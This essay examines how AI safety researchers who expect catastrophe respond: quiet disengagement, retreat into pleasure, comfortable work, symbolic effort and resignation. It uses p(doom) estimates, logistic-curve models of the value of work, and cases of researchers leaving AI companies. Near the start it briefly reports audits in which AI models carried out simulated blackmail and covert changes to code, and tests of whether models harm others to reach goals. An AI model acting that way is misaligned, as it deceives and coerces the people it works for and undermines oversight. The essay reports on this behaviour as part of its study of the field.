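# Disengagement, Retreat into Pleasure and Comfortable Work among Pessimistic AI Safety Researchers

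## Pessimism about AI and the quieter ways of responding to it

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including human extinction. Some people in the field expect to fail. Some of them protest in public or work until they are ill. Others respond more quietly. They leave to enjoy the years they think remain, choose pleasant problems that have little to do with the danger they fear, or keep working without any idea of how their work could help. There is little evidence about these quieter responses, and most of it is self-reported.

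AI safety researchers, broadly defined, do technical or policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Much of the technical work concerns alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, run automated audits for deception and use staged situations to test whether a model will do harm to reach a goal, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* (2026). Those who work on policy press governments for regulation, outside testing of new models, or a halt to the most ambitious training.

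Pessimists have both technical and political reasons. On the technical side, nobody has a method for aligning superintelligence, a still hypothetical AI more intelligent than the smartest humans. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on 9 September 2026 that the company has no plan yet for solving that problem and is not clearly on track to find one, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Audits have found simulated blackmail and covert changes to code. Eastern Eye adds that Anthropic found it was struggling to check new training environments as fast as it created them. The political reason is competition. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the day before Hubinger's post, wrote that the company understands the stakes and races anyway because its people believe no one else would act responsibly.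 Someone who is pessimistic only for the political reason can believe alignment is entirely solvable and still expect catastrophe.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, however, judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, a finding that Axios cites in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Pessimism is hard to test because it is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet.

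### How far the estimates differ

Researchers often summarise their forecast as a single number called p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The number means little unless they specify the outcome and the period. Axios notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. P(doom) also differs from a person's timelines, which are their estimate of how soon AI will transform or endanger the world, so someone can expect superintelligence in three years and still think it will probably go well.

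In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Two months later Business Insider asked six AI safety experts for their estimates, and the Indian newspaper Mint summarised the answers. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gave 15% for catastrophe or extinction over the next several decades, including 5% for the next few years. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put extinction within a decade at more than 50%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave 99.9% for extinction over the next century unless humanity fundamentally changes course. Outside this group, Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, calls every such number a wild guess and thinks doom is a lot less likely than nuclear holocaust.

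Some of this spread arises because the estimates cover different periods. A constant 10% risk per decade compounds to about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so a ten-year figure and a hundred-year figure can differ widely without any disagreement about the danger. Hardly anyone in this debate thinks the risk is constant, but the example shows why ranking people by percentage alone can mislead. Different periods don't explain the whole spread, because Hubinger and Soares both give figures for extinction within ten years, and those figures, more than 10% and more than 50%, are still far apart.

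Percentages also make differences near the ends of the scale look small. Axios gives Yampolskiy's p(doom) as 99.99%, which looks almost the same as 99.9% but leaves a tenth of the chance of survival. The difference is clearer in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of survival divided by the chance of doom. Using natural logarithms, 99.9% becomes about −6.9 and 99.99% about −9.2. That gap of 2.3 is wider than the gap of 1.7 between a p(doom) of 50% and one of 15%.

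The probabilities people give reporters are less precise than they look. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is reporting a gut feeling. Axios suggests in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Business Insider itself warned that the six people it chose to interview are not a representative sample of the field. The figures do show that people who work on the same problem, and know each other's arguments, disagree about whether catastrophe is a serious possibility or the expected result.

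### The quiet responses, and a contrast

How someone responds to such an estimate depends on how they connect it to their work. A core problem is one that the researcher believes humanity must solve or avoid to survive advanced AI. A theory of change is a stated series of steps by which a piece of work would affect the outcome. For example, a new test reveals deception in a model, the company delays the release, and a regulator then makes the test compulsory.

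*Disengagement* is a lasting reduction in effort to lower AI risk, whether or not the person changes jobs. A month off after a hard winter would not count. A policy analyst would have disengaged if she kept her job at an institute but gave up on the one bill she believed mattered, and for two years did only what her manager asked.

*Hedonic retreat* is disengagement in which a person spends the freed time or money on enjoyment because they expect little time to remain. For example, an engineer who tests models for a living might decide that the world has about five years left, resign, and spend his savings sailing with his brother. The term doesn't cover a colleague who sails every weekend to recover from work, because she isn't acting on an expectation of a short future. The term describes behavior and has no clinical meaning.

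*Comfortable work* is work that a researcher chooses because it is pleasant, tractable or rewarded, though the researcher does not think it bears on a core problem. For example, a scientist might believe that survival depends on controlling systems smarter than their makers, but spend three years measuring how politely chatbots decline requests because the experiments run overnight and the papers get accepted. Her work counts as comfortable because she does not think it bears on that problem, but a colleague who thinks control begins with refusals could run the same experiments as core work. Streetlighting, which means searching where progress is easy rather than where the answer is likely to be, is similar, but a person can do it sincerely, without having noticed that the answer probably lies elsewhere.

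*Symbolic effort* is work done for what it expresses, without a theory of how it could change the outcome. For example, a retired programmer writes each month to the directors of an AI company because he wants to have objected, though he expects nobody to read the letters. If he thought there was a one in ten thousand chance that a director would read a letter and act on it, he would have a weak theory of change, and the label would fit less well.

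All of these contrast with *reasoned reprioritization*, a change of work or effort that follows from a person's beliefs and values and that the person would reverse if those beliefs changed. For example, a researcher trained in biology might leave alignment to work on screening synthetic DNA because she now thinks that AI-designed pathogens are the nearer danger and that she is better placed to stop them. She would return to alignment if she learned that the screening did not work.

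These labels describe what people do, and one person can fit several in the same week. A researcher might spend three days on an easy benchmark and two days surfing, then sign a petition he thinks is futile. A single choice can also fit more than one label. If the engineer on the boat has thought hard, values time with his brother above a small influence on the future, and is ready to return if the outlook improves, his retreat is also a reasoned change of priorities. The term "hedonic retreat" describes how he spent his time and the expectation that led him to do so, not how well he reasoned.

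### Belief, feeling and behaviour

Believing that catastrophe is likely, feeling hopeless, and doing less work or different work are separate things, and each can occur without the other two. Talk of "doomers" or of "giving up" tends to conflate them. A researcher can put the chance of extinction within twenty years at 60% without feeling hopeless, and work exactly as she did when her estimate was 10%. Her colleague thinks the risk is about 3%. He still goes to work, but after a year of rejected papers he is convinced that nothing he does matters. A third researcher halves her hours when her twins are born, but she is cheerful and her estimate of the risk is as low as ever.

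Published statements also show that pessimism need not lead to despair or reduced effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects the world to end on its present course, declines to play the emotional role that journalists offer him. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), he attributes this to a distaste for drama, remembering that the end of the world is not about him, and a decision to stay sane. He doubts that the method will work for nearly anyone else. Soares, who puts the chance of extinction above 50%, says in Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* that he does everything he can to prevent it and does not consider it inevitable. He has paid nothing into his pension for a decade. David Krueger, who directs the nonprofit Evitable and also puts the chance of extinction above 50%, spends no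 time on retirement planning. He says in the Greek newspaper Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026) ("Pension or Apocalypse?") that he has devoted his life to the problem. Both men's neglect of retirement planning might be mistaken for a sign that they had given up.

People can also expect catastrophe, grieve over it, and keep working. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, an essay by the parent of a small child, compares expecting catastrophe to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everyone has the illness. The essay treats what to believe, what to do, where to direct attention and what to feel as separate questions. It puts the chance of a good outcome at perhaps 3% or 5% and allows for grief, but rejects retiring to the countryside because nobody knows enough to rule out a miracle. Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician who writes about psychology, similarly points out in a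 podcast post by Luisa Rodriguez that people in the early 1960s expected nuclear destruction and that some of them still found ways to act.

The three don't always occur together, but they can affect one another. The same essay observes that predicting doom can bring on depression and that depression darkens predictions. Its writer also admits to feeling drawn to certainty, because a settled bad answer can be easier to bear than an open question, and bad news hurts less when hope is already gone. So the mood that people attribute to a high p(doom) may sometimes be part of its cause. These accounts also all come from people who are still involved and willing to write or talk about it. People who held the same beliefs and drifted away have less reason to explain themselves.

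### Loud responses

Outsiders notice the louder responses to pessimism. In April 2022, a very pessimistic post by Yudkowsky coincided with a run of striking results from AI laboratories. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* recounts that some readers called for "fire alarms" and others decided to enter the field, and it advises against rash or unilateral action. Coxon's resignation post of September 2026 drew over 110 million views. People who protest, overwork or take desperate gambles are doing more, or at least something more conspicuous, but these responses can still go wrong. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* argues that a sense of emergency makes people hop between short-term schemes. For example, would-be protesters tire of slow organising and put their hopes in a video that might go viral. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI analyst who puts the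 chance of catastrophe in his lifetime at about 70%, counts burning oneself out among the things that do not help. The same person can respond both loudly and quietly at different times, since a year of frantic work can lead to disengagement.

### Merton's ritualists and retreatists

The American sociologist Robert Merton's scheme offers a compact way to classify the quiet responses. In *Social Structure and Anomie*, Merton (1938) examined how people respond when their society teaches them to want something and also prescribes how they may pursue it. They can accept or reject the goal, and accept or reject the approved means. These four combinations, plus the option of replacing both the goal and the means, make five "adaptations". The last column below applies them to AI safety, taking the prevention of catastrophe as the goal and the field's ordinary research and policy work as the means.

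| Adaptation | Goal | Approved means | Nearest case in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | kept | kept | Work on a core problem by the usual methods |
| Innovation | kept | dropped | A desperate gamble outside the rules |
| Ritualism | dropped | kept | Comfortable work, much symbolic effort |
| Retreatism | dropped | dropped | Hedonic retreat |
| Rebellion | replaced | replaced | No clear counterpart |

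The parallel extends to Merton's descriptions of ritualism and retreatism. Ritualists, in Merton's account, give up the goal as unreachable but keep following the rules, sometimes with the help of a "mythology" that makes their routines still look like means to an end. A theory of change that a researcher repeats in grant applications but does not believe would be a fair modern example. Retreatism, for Merton, begins with people who fully accepted both the goal and the rules, found that no permitted method worked, and could not bring themselves to use a forbidden one. They escape the conflict by giving up both. He also stressed that his categories describe how someone acts in a particular role, not their whole personality, and that people move between them.

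Merton's scheme fits these researchers poorly in several ways. He had in mind a goal that a whole society urges on its members, above all getting rich. Preventing an AI catastrophe is the goal of a small professional group, and a researcher who leaves it for a well-paid job and a house by the sea is a conformist by the standards of the society around her. Merton's retreatists were vagrants, outcasts and addicts, and he noted that people who keep some attachment to conventional values do not belong in the category. The quiet responses also don't always involve giving up the goal. The man writing to the directors wants humanity to survive as much as he ever did, but he no longer expects that he can do anything about it, and Merton's scheme does not account for expectations.

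Merton's typology also has no category for reasoned reprioritization. He wanted to explain how social structure pushes people toward one adaptation or another, so he did not ask whether a given person had good reasons for the move. The biologist who left alignment for DNA screening kept the goal and swapped one approved means for another, so she counts as a conformist both before and after the move.

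## Whether a low chance of success is a reason to work less

Merton did not ask whether people who give up a goal have good reasons, but a researcher who is thinking of stopping has to. The plainest argument for giving up runs as follows:

1. Catastrophe is very likely.
2. So my work barely changes the outcome.
3. Work that barely changes the outcome is not worth what it costs.
4. So I should stop.

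*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short summary of Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" essay, describes people who stop working on AI safety and either lie in bed all day with depression or spend a big technology company's salary on short-term pleasures. It treats this as a psychological problem in which people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing instead of whatever has the best chance. But someone in good spirits can also argue that a low chance of success is a reason to work less, and the argument may be sound. AI safety researchers disagree widely about whether catastrophe is likely, but this section assumes for now that it is.

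### From a high risk to a small effect

A high risk does not by itself mean that work has little effect. Suppose two patients each have a 90% chance of dying, one from an infection that an antibiotic would probably cure and the other from a disease with no treatment. A doctor who has the antibiotic should go to the first patient. Both face the same risk, so she has to choose by how much she can improve each patient's chance of survival.

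Estimating how much one more AI safety researcher helps requires a model of how humanity's chances respond to effort. The simplest model is linear, with every extra researcher adding the same amount. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this model in one of its calculations. If growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut existential risk by ten percentage points, each new person cuts it by about 0.001 percentage points, whether the risk starts at 20% or at 90%. In this model, a pessimist and an optimist who agree on how much each researcher adds have equally good reasons to work.

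No straight line can hold everywhere, since it would eventually carry a probability below 0 or above 1. The logistic curve avoids this. It is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Let p be the chance of survival, so that the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). The logistic model assumes that a given amount of work moves the log odds by the same amount whatever p is. The slope of the curve is p(1 − p), so for a small push in log odds:

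change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × push

| Chance of survival, p | p(1 − p) | Value of the same push, compared with p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | equal |
| 10% | 0.09 | about 3 times less |
| 1% | 0.0099 | about 25 times less |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | about 250 times less |

On this model, pessimism is a reason to do less. A researcher who lowers her estimate of survival from 50% to 1% should value her work at a twenty-fifth of what she did before, and some sacrifices that made sense at 50% no longer will.

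A simple model gives some reason to expect a curve of roughly this shape. Suppose that humanity survives only if alignment research reaches some level of quality in time, and that nobody knows how good the research will turn out to be. More work shifts the whole range of likely quality upward. A small shift raises the chance of reaching the required level much more if that level is near the middle of the range than if it is far above it. If the uncertainty about quality follows a logistic distribution, the model gives the formula above. With a normal distribution, the value of a small shift falls about 15-fold as the chance of success drops from 50% to 1%, instead of 25-fold. Nobody has measured the true shape, so we can be more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size.

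Yudkowsky worked through an extreme case in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Coral, a security expert, hears about a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries, whose chief has barely considered how anyone might cheat them. Her friend Amber, an investor in the company, pleads that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would do a lot of good. Coral replies that hard work doesn't add percentage points. Tactful advice might improve the odds fivefold, from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against, and the chance would still round to 0.0%. If the company had started with a 15% chance, looking for ways to reach 30% or 80% could make sense. By the same arithmetic, a fivefold improvement in the odds would lift 15% to about 47%, a gain some 80,000 times larger than in the hopeless case. Coral recommends triage, which here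 means dropping the project. That is different from giving up on secure drones, and the one alternative she can think of is a rival company run by someone better.

Few published estimates of AI risk are close to a million to one. For every p between 10% and 90%, the factor p(1 − p) stays between 0.09 and 0.25. Gleave puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%, which gives a factor of about 0.13. Mowshowitz's estimate is about 70%, which gives 0.21. If their estimates covered the same outcome and period, the logistic model would give Mowshowitz, the more pessimistic of the two, the stronger reason to work. As p(doom) rises, the factor falls steeply only above about 90%, and at Yampolskiy's 99.9% it is 0.001. The curve is symmetrical, so someone who is 99% sure that humanity will survive has the same factor as someone who is 99% sure that it won't.

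*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* asks whether there is any project that a person would firmly exclude at a p(doom) of 1–10% but include at 90–99%. A commenter who works on prioritisation disagrees that the figure matters so little. He says credible estimates would be worth more to him than billions of dollars, because they affect how to divide budgets across causes and even whether an action, such as racing to build advanced AI, helps or harms. A person's p(doom) may well matter little when she is choosing between two alignment projects but a great deal when she is choosing between alignment and malaria. This distinction also limits Yudkowsky's proposal that pessimists aim to raise the log odds of survival. At any fixed p, that aim ranks alignment projects in the same order as aiming to raise the probability of survival. But to compare alignment with malaria,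 she also needs to know that each unit of log odds adds 25 times less to the probability of survival at 1% than at 50%, and she will miss this if she counts only in log odds.

Considering each small push separately can also hide the value of a large joint effort. Below 50% the logistic curve bends upward, so each push makes the next one more valuable. Starting from 1%, a push of one unit of log odds raises the chance of survival to about 2.7%, a second to 6.9%, a third to 17% and a fourth to 36%. If a thousand researchers each consider only the first small push and stop working, they also lose the gains from the later ones. A researcher's p should therefore include the work she expects from everyone else. If she expects a large effort from others, her own push starts from a higher p and is worth more.

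### What a small effect is worth

Work that barely changes the chance of a good outcome can still be worth doing if the outcome matters enough. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of survival at 1%, and their whole career raises the log odds by one millionth. The chance of survival then rises by 0.0099 × 0.000001, or about one in 100 million. With 8 billion people alive, that saves about 80 lives in expectation. If the chance of survival were 50%, the same increase in log odds would save about 2,000.

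Whether 80 lives justify the career depends on what else she could do with it. According to the post on microdooms, it costs roughly $5,000 to save a life through the charities most highly recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Saving 80 lives would then cost $400,000, which an engineer could donate over forty years at $10,000 a year. A pessimist whose push is one millionth might therefore do more good by leaving AI safety for a well-paid job, provided she gave the money away. If her push were a hundred times larger, she would have to donate $40 million to save as many lives, and hardly anyone earns enough to do that.

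Nothing supports assuming a push of one millionth in log odds rather than one ten-thousandth. The same post measures careers in "microdooms", or reductions of one millionth in the probability of existential catastrophe, each equivalent to saving about 8,000 living people in expectation. Its linear model gives 10 microdooms for an extra career. A model with diminishing returns gives 49, on the assumption that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. Another model, in which a tenth of the people have 90% of the impact, gives 31 for the median professional and 286 for the average one. That average comes from dividing the ten-point reduction that the model assumes the field is already achieving by its 350 members. The post describes the models as "extremely naive". To reach even 10 microdooms at a survival chance of 1%, a researcher would need a push of about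 0.001 in log odds, a thousand times the one in the example above.

Readers of that post gave several reasons to lower such figures, including that most research has little influence and that someone else might have produced the same result a little later. One commenter recalled Holden Karnofsky's 2011 warning, made while he was at GiveWell, against taking expected-value estimates literally. The commenter added that people working on global health get much clearer feedback on their estimates than people working on AI safety do.

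A researcher's work can also push the odds down. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different assumptions* quotes a speaker who raises, without quite endorsing, the possibility that well-meant publicity about AI risk contributed to the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up AI progress. Suppose a researcher thinks her work has a 60% chance of pushing the log odds up by a millionth and a 40% chance of pushing them down by the same amount. Her expected push is a fifth of a millionth, and the 80 lives become 16. If she comes to think her work is more likely to harm than help, the high stakes become a reason to stop at once.

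Even if the figure of 80 lives were reliable, it would describe a career that has a one in 100 million chance of saving everybody and will almost certainly save nobody. In the worst version of this problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little you believe him, he can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. People who object to AI safety work on these grounds sometimes cite p(doom), which doesn't measure how likely one person is to make the difference. That chance could be tiny even if p(doom) were 50%. In the discussion of *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, one participant denies that the chance is very small, and another asks what it could be when so many others are working on the same all-or-nothing outcome. Another commenter argues that a vote has some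 value even when it doesn't decide an election, because totals influence what politicians do next. Work that fails to prevent extinction can't have this kind of later influence, because nobody survives.

Some people handle such cases by ignoring any probability below a cut-off. With a cut-off of one in a million, the researcher in the example could ignore the chance that her career would save everyone. But 10,000 researchers like her would together have about a one in 10,000 chance of saving everyone, which is well above the cut-off, and it would be odd if each could ignore her share of a chance that the group should not ignore. There is no agreed solution. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* points out that hopeful people face the same difficulty, because a plan with almost no chance of bringing about a utopia invites the same suspicion as a warning about an almost impossible disaster.

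Counting future generations makes the stakes much larger, but pessimism can reduce this effect. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses a model in which every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction. At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries, compared with nearly a thousand at 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is therefore worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2% per century than when it is 20%, because at 20% humanity would probably go extinct soon even if it survived this century. Halving this century's risk is worth the same at either level, because a higher risk makes the cut larger but the future shorter, and the two effects cancel out.

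Thorstad allows an exception. If the present is a "time of perils" and the risk will fall to a very low level once humanity gets through it, the future can be long enough to make saving humanity now enormously valuable. He doubts that the evidence supports such a fall in risk. Some AI pessimists do expect it once humanity has survived the arrival of superintelligence, so the exception applies on their view. The figure of 80 lives does not depend on how long the future lasts, because it counts only people alive today.

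### Choosing work for the worlds where it could matter

Someone who puts survival at 3% may think that most possible futures are nearly hopeless and a few are fairly hopeful, rather than that each has a 3% chance of ending well. To find the value of her work, she multiplies each future's probability by the push her work would give in it, by p(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival in that future, and by the value of survival. She then adds up the results. The table below does this for an invented pessimist, assuming that the push and the value of survival are the same in every future.

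| Possible world | Probability | Chance of survival in it | p(1 − p) | Share of the work's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances suddenly and nobody slows down | 80% | 0.1% | 0.001 | 4% |
| AI advances fast, but some companies cooperate | 15% | 5% | 0.0475 | 36% |
| A public scare makes governments willing to slow down | 5% | 40% | 0.24 | 60% |

Her overall chance of survival is 2.8%. The world with the public scare accounts for 60% of the value of her work, although she gives it a probability of only 5%, while the world she expects accounts for 4%. The average of p(1 − p) across the three worlds is about 0.020, lower than the 0.027 she would get by putting 2.8% into the formula, because the average is always lower when the chance of survival differs between worlds.

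It can therefore make sense to choose work that will probably be useless. Suppose she could draft inspection rules for AI data centres. The rules would do nothing unless governments wanted to slow down, but if the scare happened, they would help three times as much as her general work. Overall, they would be worth about 1.8 times as much as that work, even though she is 95% sure that nobody will use them. She can choose to draft them without believing that the scare is coming, because that is the case in which she can do the most.

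This reasoning fails when people repeat it. Suppose the rules would help only if a rival power also signed the agreement, the companies did not hide their chips, and a particular minister stayed in office, and suppose each of these had a one in five chance if the scare happened. The chance of all three would be 0.8%, and the project would be worth about 70 times less than the general work she set aside for it. Each assumption can seem as reasonable as the one before, and someone who never writes them down may not notice how unlikely the combination has become. One commenter on Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* remembers Yudkowsky saying that a person can safely make such an assumption about once.

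Ladish, who encourages pessimists to look for the remaining ways to win, distinguishes comfortable assumptions from conditions necessary for human survival. If every surviving world is one in which governments can verify a slowdown, our analyst can assume that they can without losing anything from the sum over worlds, since her work would save nobody in the other worlds. But if she assumes that one minister stays in office, she leaves out the worlds in which the next minister would have listened too. Ladish therefore considers it legitimate to work on one necessary part of a plan even when the other parts look unlikely to happen.

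A losing card player can work out which cards would still save her, but several of Ladish's commenters object that researchers have no such list. They say a researcher who puts all her effort into the one hopeful scenario she has thought of may ruin the chances of success in others. This is a reason to spend some effort finding out which scenarios could still turn out well, and to avoid plans that would do serious damage if the hoped-for scenario didn't happen.

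### How short timelines change the choice of projects

It is also uncertain when advanced AI will arrive, and a project that finishes too late does nothing. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord urges people to plan with a spread of dates instead of a single year. A book with a one in five chance of coming out too late still keeps 80% of its expected value. The loss is larger for someone with shorter timelines. Ord takes the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, to imply a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current American presidential term and a 35% chance that it arrives in the next. On those figures, a project that pays off by January 2029 has a 72% chance of being in time, compared with 37% for one that pays off in January 2033. If both are worthless when late, the slower project has to be about twice as good to be worth choosing.

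In its research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If the date is 2027, outreach to high-school and college students is worth much less, and so is backing politicians for junior offices from which they might rise. Detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that already work are worth more in that case.

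Forethought says that a person should consider both how likely short and long timelines are and how much she could achieve under each, but its note compares only how much she could achieve. Short timelines leave more risk to reduce and fewer people working to reduce it, while longer ones give the field time to gather money, researchers and understanding. Forethought also tentatively estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came around 2035 than if it came by 2027. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do more good by focusing on the 2027 case only if she could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this, while funders would do more good by focusing on the later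 date.

Short timelines are a common reason for pessimism, but they may also increase how much a researcher's work this year can improve the odds of survival, which would weaken the argument for giving up. A commenter on Ord's essay, who puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years at 50%, argues that most people should concentrate on short timelines. He thinks work aimed at them is easier to target and usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at later dates is less useful if AI arrives sooner. For a newcomer who needs six years of training, though, short timelines are a reason to look for a faster way to contribute.

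*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) compares work done early with work done close to the danger. Early research may address the wrong problem because distant threats are hard to see clearly. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Recruiting people, building skills and correcting the field's direction were better done early, because their benefits had time to grow. He relied on expert surveys that gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. By this reasoning, someone who now expects it within five years is already in the late period and should turn from recruitment to direct work.

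Research that must go through many stages in order is hard to fit into a short period. Ord compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one floor before they start the next. If a theory of alignment needs ten years of successive results and only five years remain, doubling the staff may not help. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that human researchers needn't finish. They can hand an incomplete research agenda to AI systems able to continue it, which would leave less for the AI to decide about what to study. But the agenda could be mistaken, and the systems might then pursue the mistake much faster than people could. A theorist who relies on this argument also has reason to spend part of this year writing out her open problems, because she can't hand over an agenda that exists only in her head.

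## Leaving the work

A researcher who decides her work is no longer worth the effort may resign, but people resign for many other reasons, and some who have given up keep their jobs. It helps to distinguish between leaving an employer, leaving the field, and staying in a job while doing less.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for the AI research organisation METR, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He changed employers but stayed in the field, although he wrote afterwards that humanity may not survive the race to build machines much smarter than people. An alignment researcher who takes a job designing wind turbines has left the field. The policy analyst who gave up on her bill stayed with her employer and in the field, though she cut her effort far more than Benton did.

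Counting departures from a single company doesn't distinguish between these. Nolan (2025) recalls in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who once worked on long-term risks there had left. Kokotajlo was one of those who left, and he went on to start a team that forecasts how AI will develop. PC Gamer names three people who left Anthropic early in 2026, including the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro, and says all three seemed to be staying in or around the AI industry.

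### Reasons for leaving

| Reason | What the person thinks | What might bring them back |
|---|---|---|
| Despair | Nothing that anyone does will prevent catastrophe | A credible sign that something could work |
| Exhaustion | The work matters, but I can't go on with it | Rest or a lighter job |
| Protest | My employer is doing harm and I won't take part | A change in the employer's conduct |
| Disagreement about methods | The goal is right, but this approach won't reach it | A project with a different approach |
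| Lack of a job | I would do the work if someone paid me | A salary |
| Better use of time | I could do more good, or live better, elsewhere | News that the work achieves more than I thought |

Despair is the only reason for leaving that requires believing the situation is hopeless. Optimists can leave for any of the other reasons, and so can pessimists who are not in despair. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for instance, turned from technical research toward public communication and policy because its leaders no longer expected the research to succeed in time, and they kept working.

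People often have several reasons for leaving, and one can turn into another. After two years of failed applications, "nobody will hire me" can become "it wouldn't have helped anyway", which hurts less. People may also give the reason that is easiest to say aloud, such as telling colleagues they disagree with the research agenda when they can't face opening their laptop.

### Exit, voice and neglect

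In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation they deal with gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Exit can weaken voice because the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained most effectively, are often the first to leave.

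Hirschman observed that someone who leaves an organisation whose actions affect everybody still has to live with those actions, unlike a customer who stops buying a brand of coffee. The choice is therefore often between speaking up from inside and speaking up from outside. The same applies to a researcher who expects superintelligence to endanger everyone, since resigning doesn't make them any safer.

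Some Anthropic employees spoke out in September 2026 without resigning. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them toward better behaviour. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports both statements, along with a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development. Mowshowitz argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies discourage current staff from discussing extinction, mostly through cultural pressure, and that the most worried therefore feel they must resign to talk about it. Hubinger and Marks evidently didn't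 have to, but both hold senior posts, and a new engineer might feel less free to speak.

Hirschman's scheme has no obvious place for an employee who stays, says nothing and stops trying. In the 1980s, psychologists and management researchers including Caryl Rusbult and Dan Farrell added *neglect* for this response. They described exit and voice as active, and loyalty and neglect as passive. A loyal employee waits quietly for conditions to improve, while a neglectful one lets them deteriorate by turning up late, making more mistakes or using working hours for private business.

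Neglect comes closer than exit or voice to describing a researcher who has quietly disengaged, but it is defined by what an employer wants rather than by what would reduce the risk from AI. Suppose a researcher arrives on time and publishes three good papers a year, all on questions she thinks have no bearing on human survival. She has disengaged, though her employer has nothing to complain about. Her colleague skips meetings to work on a project his manager has cancelled, because he believes it bears on a core problem. His attendance record would make him look neglectful, even though he hasn't disengaged.

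### Adler and Sharma

Steven Adler, who led safety research and programmes at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left in late 2024 after four years. Nolan quotes him as saying he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". When he thought about where to raise a future family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would survive that long. He blamed a "really bad equilibrium" in which even a responsible company has to speed up because others can cut corners to catch up. He hoped the companies would be candid about the regulation needed to stop this.

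Adler's remark about retirement is weak evidence of a hedonic retreat, because he did not say that he had stopped saving or planned to stop working on AI risk, and he described a problem that regulation could change. Nolan places his departure in an "exodus" of safety researchers from OpenAI, beside that of Jan Leike, who said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Leike was accusing his employer, whereas Adler, in the passages that Nolan quotes, was mainly describing a trap that had caught every company. Adler continued to use voice from outside OpenAI by writing about AI safety, including an opinion article in the *New York Times* in October 2025 that questioned the company's safety claims.

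Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 looks more like a retreat. He had led the company's Safeguards Research Team and worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes his letter to colleagues, in which he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He thought the world was in peril from a series of interconnected crises, including AI. He hoped to explore a poetry degree and devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech". According to PC Gamer, he added on X that he would move back to the United Kingdom and become "invisible for a period of time".

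These statements show a conflict over values and a wish to live differently. Sharma does not say in any of them that time is short, that safety work has no chance, or that he means to enjoy the years that remain. He gave a conditional warning that humanity faces the consequences if its wisdom does not grow along with its power. Reading the poetry as hedonic retreat requires assuming that he expected a short future. Sharma may also have seen poetry as a way to speak courageously, which would make it closer to voice than to retreat.

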